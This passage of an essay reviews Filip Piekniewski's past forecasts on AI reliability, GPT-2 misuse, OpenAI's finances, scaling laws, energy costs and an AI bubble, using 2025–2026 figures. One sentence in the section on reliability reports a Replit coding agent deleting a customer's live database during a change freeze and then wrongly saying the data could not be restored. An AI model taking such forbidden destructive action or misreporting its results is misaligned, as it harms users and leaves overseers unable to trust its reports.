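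Succeeding half the time is a low standard, so Piekniewski's point about reliability still applies. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), found that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of human work. On that model, an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Such an agent is very useful to a programmer who can throw away a bad attempt, but would be a poor choice for a job that allows only one attempt.

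Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, made a related point in an October 2025 interview. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, by strangecosmos, quotes him describing progress from demonstration to product as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He exempted "vibe coding", in which people let a model write software and hardly look at the code. That exemption holds only while nothing important depends on the software. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and the customer recovered it from a backup.

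### The GPT-2 release and misuse

In May 2019 Piekniewski wrote that GPT-2's text looked reasonable, but that he did not see how anyone could abuse it for fake news or spam, or use it for anything "beyond amusement". Six months later, with the full model public, he noted with satisfaction that the world "did not implode".

OpenAI said it held the model back because of the risk of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. It had not expressed the fear Piekniewski mocked, that the model might harm the future of humanity, so the world's survival doesn't show whether its concerns were justified. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The delay was meant to give people time to discuss the risks.

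He also wrote that the replication by Aaron Gokaslan, and the criticism around it, had "eventually forced" OpenAI to publish the original. Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released their version in August 2019 and put the computing cost at about $50,000. Their replication is strong evidence that secrecy could not have lasted. But OpenAI had announced a staged release in May, and a retrospective by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the later stages to August and November. Gokaslan may have hastened the last stage without forcing it. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a replication in open defiance of OpenAI, then kept it private after talking to the company and others.

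Piekniewski argued that, until OpenAI released the full model, GPT-2 might as well be a "mechanical Turk", a machine with a person hidden inside. According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers also objected that they could not verify the results, and they suspected a publicity stunt, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's caution.

When OpenAI published the largest model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which supports Piekniewski. But it also reported a survey by partners at Cornell University in which people gave the model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. That counts against his doubt that the model could produce fake news, and with GPT-3 the doubt became untenable. Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* describes fake news articles that readers could detect at rates barely above chance, and a self-help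 post by GPT-3 that reached the top of the forum Hacker News while hardly anyone suspected a hoax.

Language models were later used to write spam. In a 2024 study of automated phishing, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself got 54% of recipients to click on a link, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam.

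Political influence campaigns show a more mixed result. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven false names, but their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. AI-written text alone seems to have achieved little here, but it did more for people who already had a front organization or a way into the press. These people are among the users Piekniewski could not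 imagine in 2019.

Piekniewski is not known to have said whether AI could cause human extinction. He warned that people would rely on machines that do not understand the physical world, and after May 2021 he repeated that AI could not be trusted with decisions that put lives at risk in cars. Arguments about extinction usually concern far more capable systems. In 2019 he had written that he did not believe OpenAI could build a generally intelligent system, so he had little reason to worry about what one might do.

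## The money behind the models

The same disbelief led Piekniewski to attack OpenAI as a business. In May 2019 he wrote that it had "turned into a total scam". OpenAI had begun as a non-profit and had just set up a company in which outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Piekniewski mocked the cap, and the only reason he could see for the new company was that OpenAI could no longer raise money as a charity.

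OpenAI had given that reason openly in March, when it announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff and wanted the new structure to raise capital. Piekniewski was right not to take the cap seriously, since OpenAI dropped it when it restructured in October 2025.

His main evidence was an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's new chief executive, about how the company would make money. "We have no idea how we may one day generate revenue," Altman said. OpenAI had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said he really believed it. Piekniewski argued that finding revenue ought to be much easier than inventing general intelligence.

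This is fair criticism of a business plan but weak evidence of a scam, which requires deception, because Altman had told a public audience that there was no plan. In April 2020 Piekniewski went further and called OpenAI "a fraud" and an "egregious money grab", after reading a long article about it in Technology Review. He concluded that its leaders had no idea how to build general intelligence and were just running existing methods on ever larger computers, like a fireworks shop that calls itself a "moon rocket laboratory". He also objected that staff had to show loyalty to the company's charter and that their pay partly depended on it. An organization can have all these faults without cheating anyone. He came closer to alleging deception when he wrote that OpenAI's publicity often did not hold up under scrutiny. One example was the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, which by his account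 succeeded only 20% of the time.

### From no revenue to $50 billion

In June 2020, two months after that post, OpenAI began selling access to its language models over the internet. It had found a source of revenue before building a generally intelligent system to suggest one. That revenue was still small in 2022. IBKR Campus, citing the news site The Information, put it in the "low tens of millions of dollars" for the year and said the company was losing money.

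OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's had grown more than a thousandfold in four years but had hardly changed in the last two months. A figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, which Axios reported in October was higher because it counted sales through partners in full.

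OpenAI still loses a great deal of money. The Next Web reported the company's third-quarter results in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic's results for the same quarter come from a securities filing, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
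|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | almost 3 times | about 12 times |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.57 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | about $2.09 | about $1.03 |

The comparison is rough because companies usually exclude some costs from an adjusted loss. Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and it blamed the new loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

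Piekniewski's complaint that OpenAI had no revenue was accurate in 2019 but out of date by the following summer. His remark that it had made "exactly zero profit" stayed accurate for longer. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a company selling language models can avoid losses like OpenAI's, though they show only one profitable quarter.

He also had a reason, taken from others, to expect such companies to struggle. In early 2020 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked whether AI companies were more like software firms or service firms. A software firm can serve another customer at almost no cost, while an AI company has to pay for more computing and often for people to handle unusual cases. Andreessen Horowitz advised startups to choose narrow problems. The blogger Scott Locklin replied that narrow problems meant small markets, which could not produce the growth venture capitalists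 need. Piekniewski agreed, and added that AI made up perhaps 10% to 15% of the technical ingenuity in his own company's shops. He also pointed to Atrium, a startup that had raised $65 million in 2018 to replace lawyers' work with AI and was then closing.

The point about costs applies to chatbots, since every answer takes computing time, but the point about small markets does not. Piekniewski and Locklin had assumed that each use of AI would need its own product, with its own data and engineers. A general language model lets one company sell the same product to programmers, students and lawyers. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* (2025), an article critical of the boom, the Institute for New Economic Thinking reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

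Anthropic's future bills are a bigger concern than its recent loss. The filing disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The company can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep supplying money. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but few companies of this size could keep that up for long.

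### Money that comes back to the investor

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That November Piekniewski repeated a rumour that much of the money would go back to Microsoft as fees for Azure, its cloud computing service. The rumour was plausible because the companies had announced that Azure would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and computing was among OpenAI's largest costs.

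Such an arrangement can make business look better than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in gross profit, and it also owns shares in the lab. But it has only got back the money it invested, minus the cost of the chips, and nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the lab later earns enough from its customers, the chipmaker has made a good investment. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses the value of its shares and a major customer, and anyone who bought its stock because of the $7 billion profit loses too.

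Deals of this kind have since become far larger. New Left Review described a plan by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, in effect paying for demand for its own products. It also wrote that OpenAI was spending almost twice its revenue on Azure. In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's stake was valued at about $135 billion. Piekniewski noticed the pattern early, but his only evidence was a rumour and he did not explain why the pattern mattered.

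It is less clear whether this financing is now failing. In a paper discussed on the blog DSHR (July 2026), Grogan argues that the circular deals that inflated the AI labs' valuations are collapsing. But the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and that its first-day closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors outside the circle were evidently still willing to buy. The circular deals remain a risk because a lab that cut its spending would reduce its suppliers' sales, and therefore their ability to invest in labs.

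### Ten thousand times the computing power

Piekniewski also had a technical reason to expect the growth to stop, which updated his 2018 argument about scaling. In the same November post, he cited OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used in AI was doubling every 3.5 months. He rounded this to tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold since 2015, and noted that accuracy on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling test, "had barely moved".

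His arithmetic is sound. Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies computing power by a little under 11 in a year and by about 13,000 in four years. But the top system on OpenAI's chart was AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. He extended the trend by two years and then compared it with the results of image classifiers, which used far less computing power. Nobody had used 10,000 times as much on ImageNet, so the comparison cannot show how much that would have helped.

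Accuracy had also improved more than he suggested. The best network of 2015 gave the wrong first answer for about 19% of the pictures, and by mid-2019 the best published figure was about 14%. The gain was only five percentage points, but it removed more than a quarter of the errors. Piekniewski conceded that this score was "probably not the best measure".

Two months later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) provided a better measure for language models. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and recorded each model's average penalty for its predictions of the next word. When they divided computing power well between model size and training length, the penalty fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing power. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the penalty by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

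With 10,000 times the computing power, the penalty falls to about 63% of what it was. A model that started with an average penalty of 3.0 would end at about 1.9, and its perplexity would fall from about 20 to between 6 and 7. Halving the penalty would take about a million times the computing power.

So Piekniewski was right that returns diminish steeply, but he missed that they could diminish regularly enough for a company to estimate the gain before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern over ranges of as much as seven powers of ten. Gwern later wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent". Piekniewski (2020) allowed for some of this in *AI the no bullshit approach*, written in June, eleven days after OpenAI presented GPT-3. He wrote that learning from data had proved "somewhat scalable" but had "severe limits".

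The self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics had faced similar diminishing returns and gone out of business. Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI News #57* summarized the account of Starsky's chief executive, in which each small improvement took exponentially more data and safety became too expensive to reach. Piekniewski quoted the same account as support for what he had been writing for years. But diminishing returns can ruin a driverless truck company because its trucks earn nothing until their errors are extremely rare, whereas a language model company can sell a mediocre model today and a better one next year.

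Progress on harder tests also shows why ImageNet was a poor guide. Long Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The rise somewhat overstates the improvement, because Phan and colleagues had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low initial scores, and because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools. Even so, nobody looking at the ImageNet chart would have expected a gain of 66 points in under two years.

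Bigger training runs may not be the only cause of the gain on the exam, because labs have also put computing power into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before they answer. Grogan, in the paper that DSHR discussed, argues that these methods are replacing the older kind of scaling. If so, Piekniewski was partly right about the limits of one method but wrong to expect progress to stop there.

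### The power bill

Piekniewski also expected slowing gains in energy efficiency to end the growth. Koomey's law describes how many calculations a computer can do with a given amount of electricity. That number used to double about every year and a half, but since about 2000 each doubling has taken about two and a half years. He argued that training a large model would therefore keep costing millions of dollars in electricity, and that the utility company would soon put an end to the "AI hyper-growth party".

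The slowdown he pointed to in energy efficiency gains makes little difference at the pace of growth he assumed. If computing power grows elevenfold a year, electricity use grows about sevenfold at the old rate of improvement and a little over eightfold at the new one.

He also overestimated how much of the cost was electricity. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $130,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), put energy at 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the largest models. Chips and staff cost much more, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power to run them.

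Power and permission to build are harder to get. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Piekniewski had expected electricity costs to stop the labs by making training too expensive, but the resistance is instead coming from voters worried about their own bills.

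### Calling the crash

Piekniewski had announced the crash several times by then. "The AI bubble is bursting," he wrote in May 2019. He cited the closure of two robot makers, Jibo and Anki, and the Ontario government's decision to cut its AI spending, which he called the "first serious frostbite" of the coming winter. These were small events, and the failure of two companies that sold household robots and toys was weak evidence about the rest of AI.

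In *DeflAition*, his most recent post tagged "AI winter", Piekniewski expected the pandemic to speed up the decline. He plotted three valuations of the self-driving company Waymo, which fell from $175 billion to $105 billion to $30 billion, and remarked that on this trend it would be worth nothing by 2021 at the latest. The remark was partly a joke, and the chart mixed analysts' estimates with the price investors had actually paid. In February 2026 Waymo raised money at a valuation of $126 billion. Piekniewski was more accurate about Zoox, another self-driving company, which he thought might lose its value even faster. Amazon bought it in June 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion, down from an earlier valuation of $3.2 billion.

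In May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, Piekniewski wrote that the hype around deep learning was "now deflating pretty strongly". In January 2023, MIT Technology Review asked whether a weak economy would bring on another AI winter. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge expected less money for long-term research and more pressure to turn AI into products, rather than a full winter. Piekniewski is not known to have written about the finances of AI companies since ChatGPT came out.

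Others have since made the same forecast and have also been wrong. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus wrote that he had just predicted a collapse in 2025 and now thought it was "days or weeks" away. It did not come then, or in 2025. A person can believe there is a bubble without thinking the technology is worthless. Altman, for example, agreed that investors were "overexcited about AI", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman sees AI hype peaking*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* places the danger in OpenAI rather than in AI as a whole. That is closer to what Piekniewski wrote about OpenAI than to his forecasts of a general AI winter.

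Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI, the opposite of the error he warned about. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders, whose promises Piekniewski most distrusted, were only slightly too optimistic.

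Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. How OpenAI counts its sales is disputed, but the forecast was too low even using OpenAI's more cautious figure of $50 billion, which adds up to $118 billion with Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion. Todd expected more than most people did, but his forecast was also too low. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

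A crash is still possible, because share prices already reflect expectations of much more growth. Investors who bought Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading paid about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. They could lose most of their money even if revenue kept rising.
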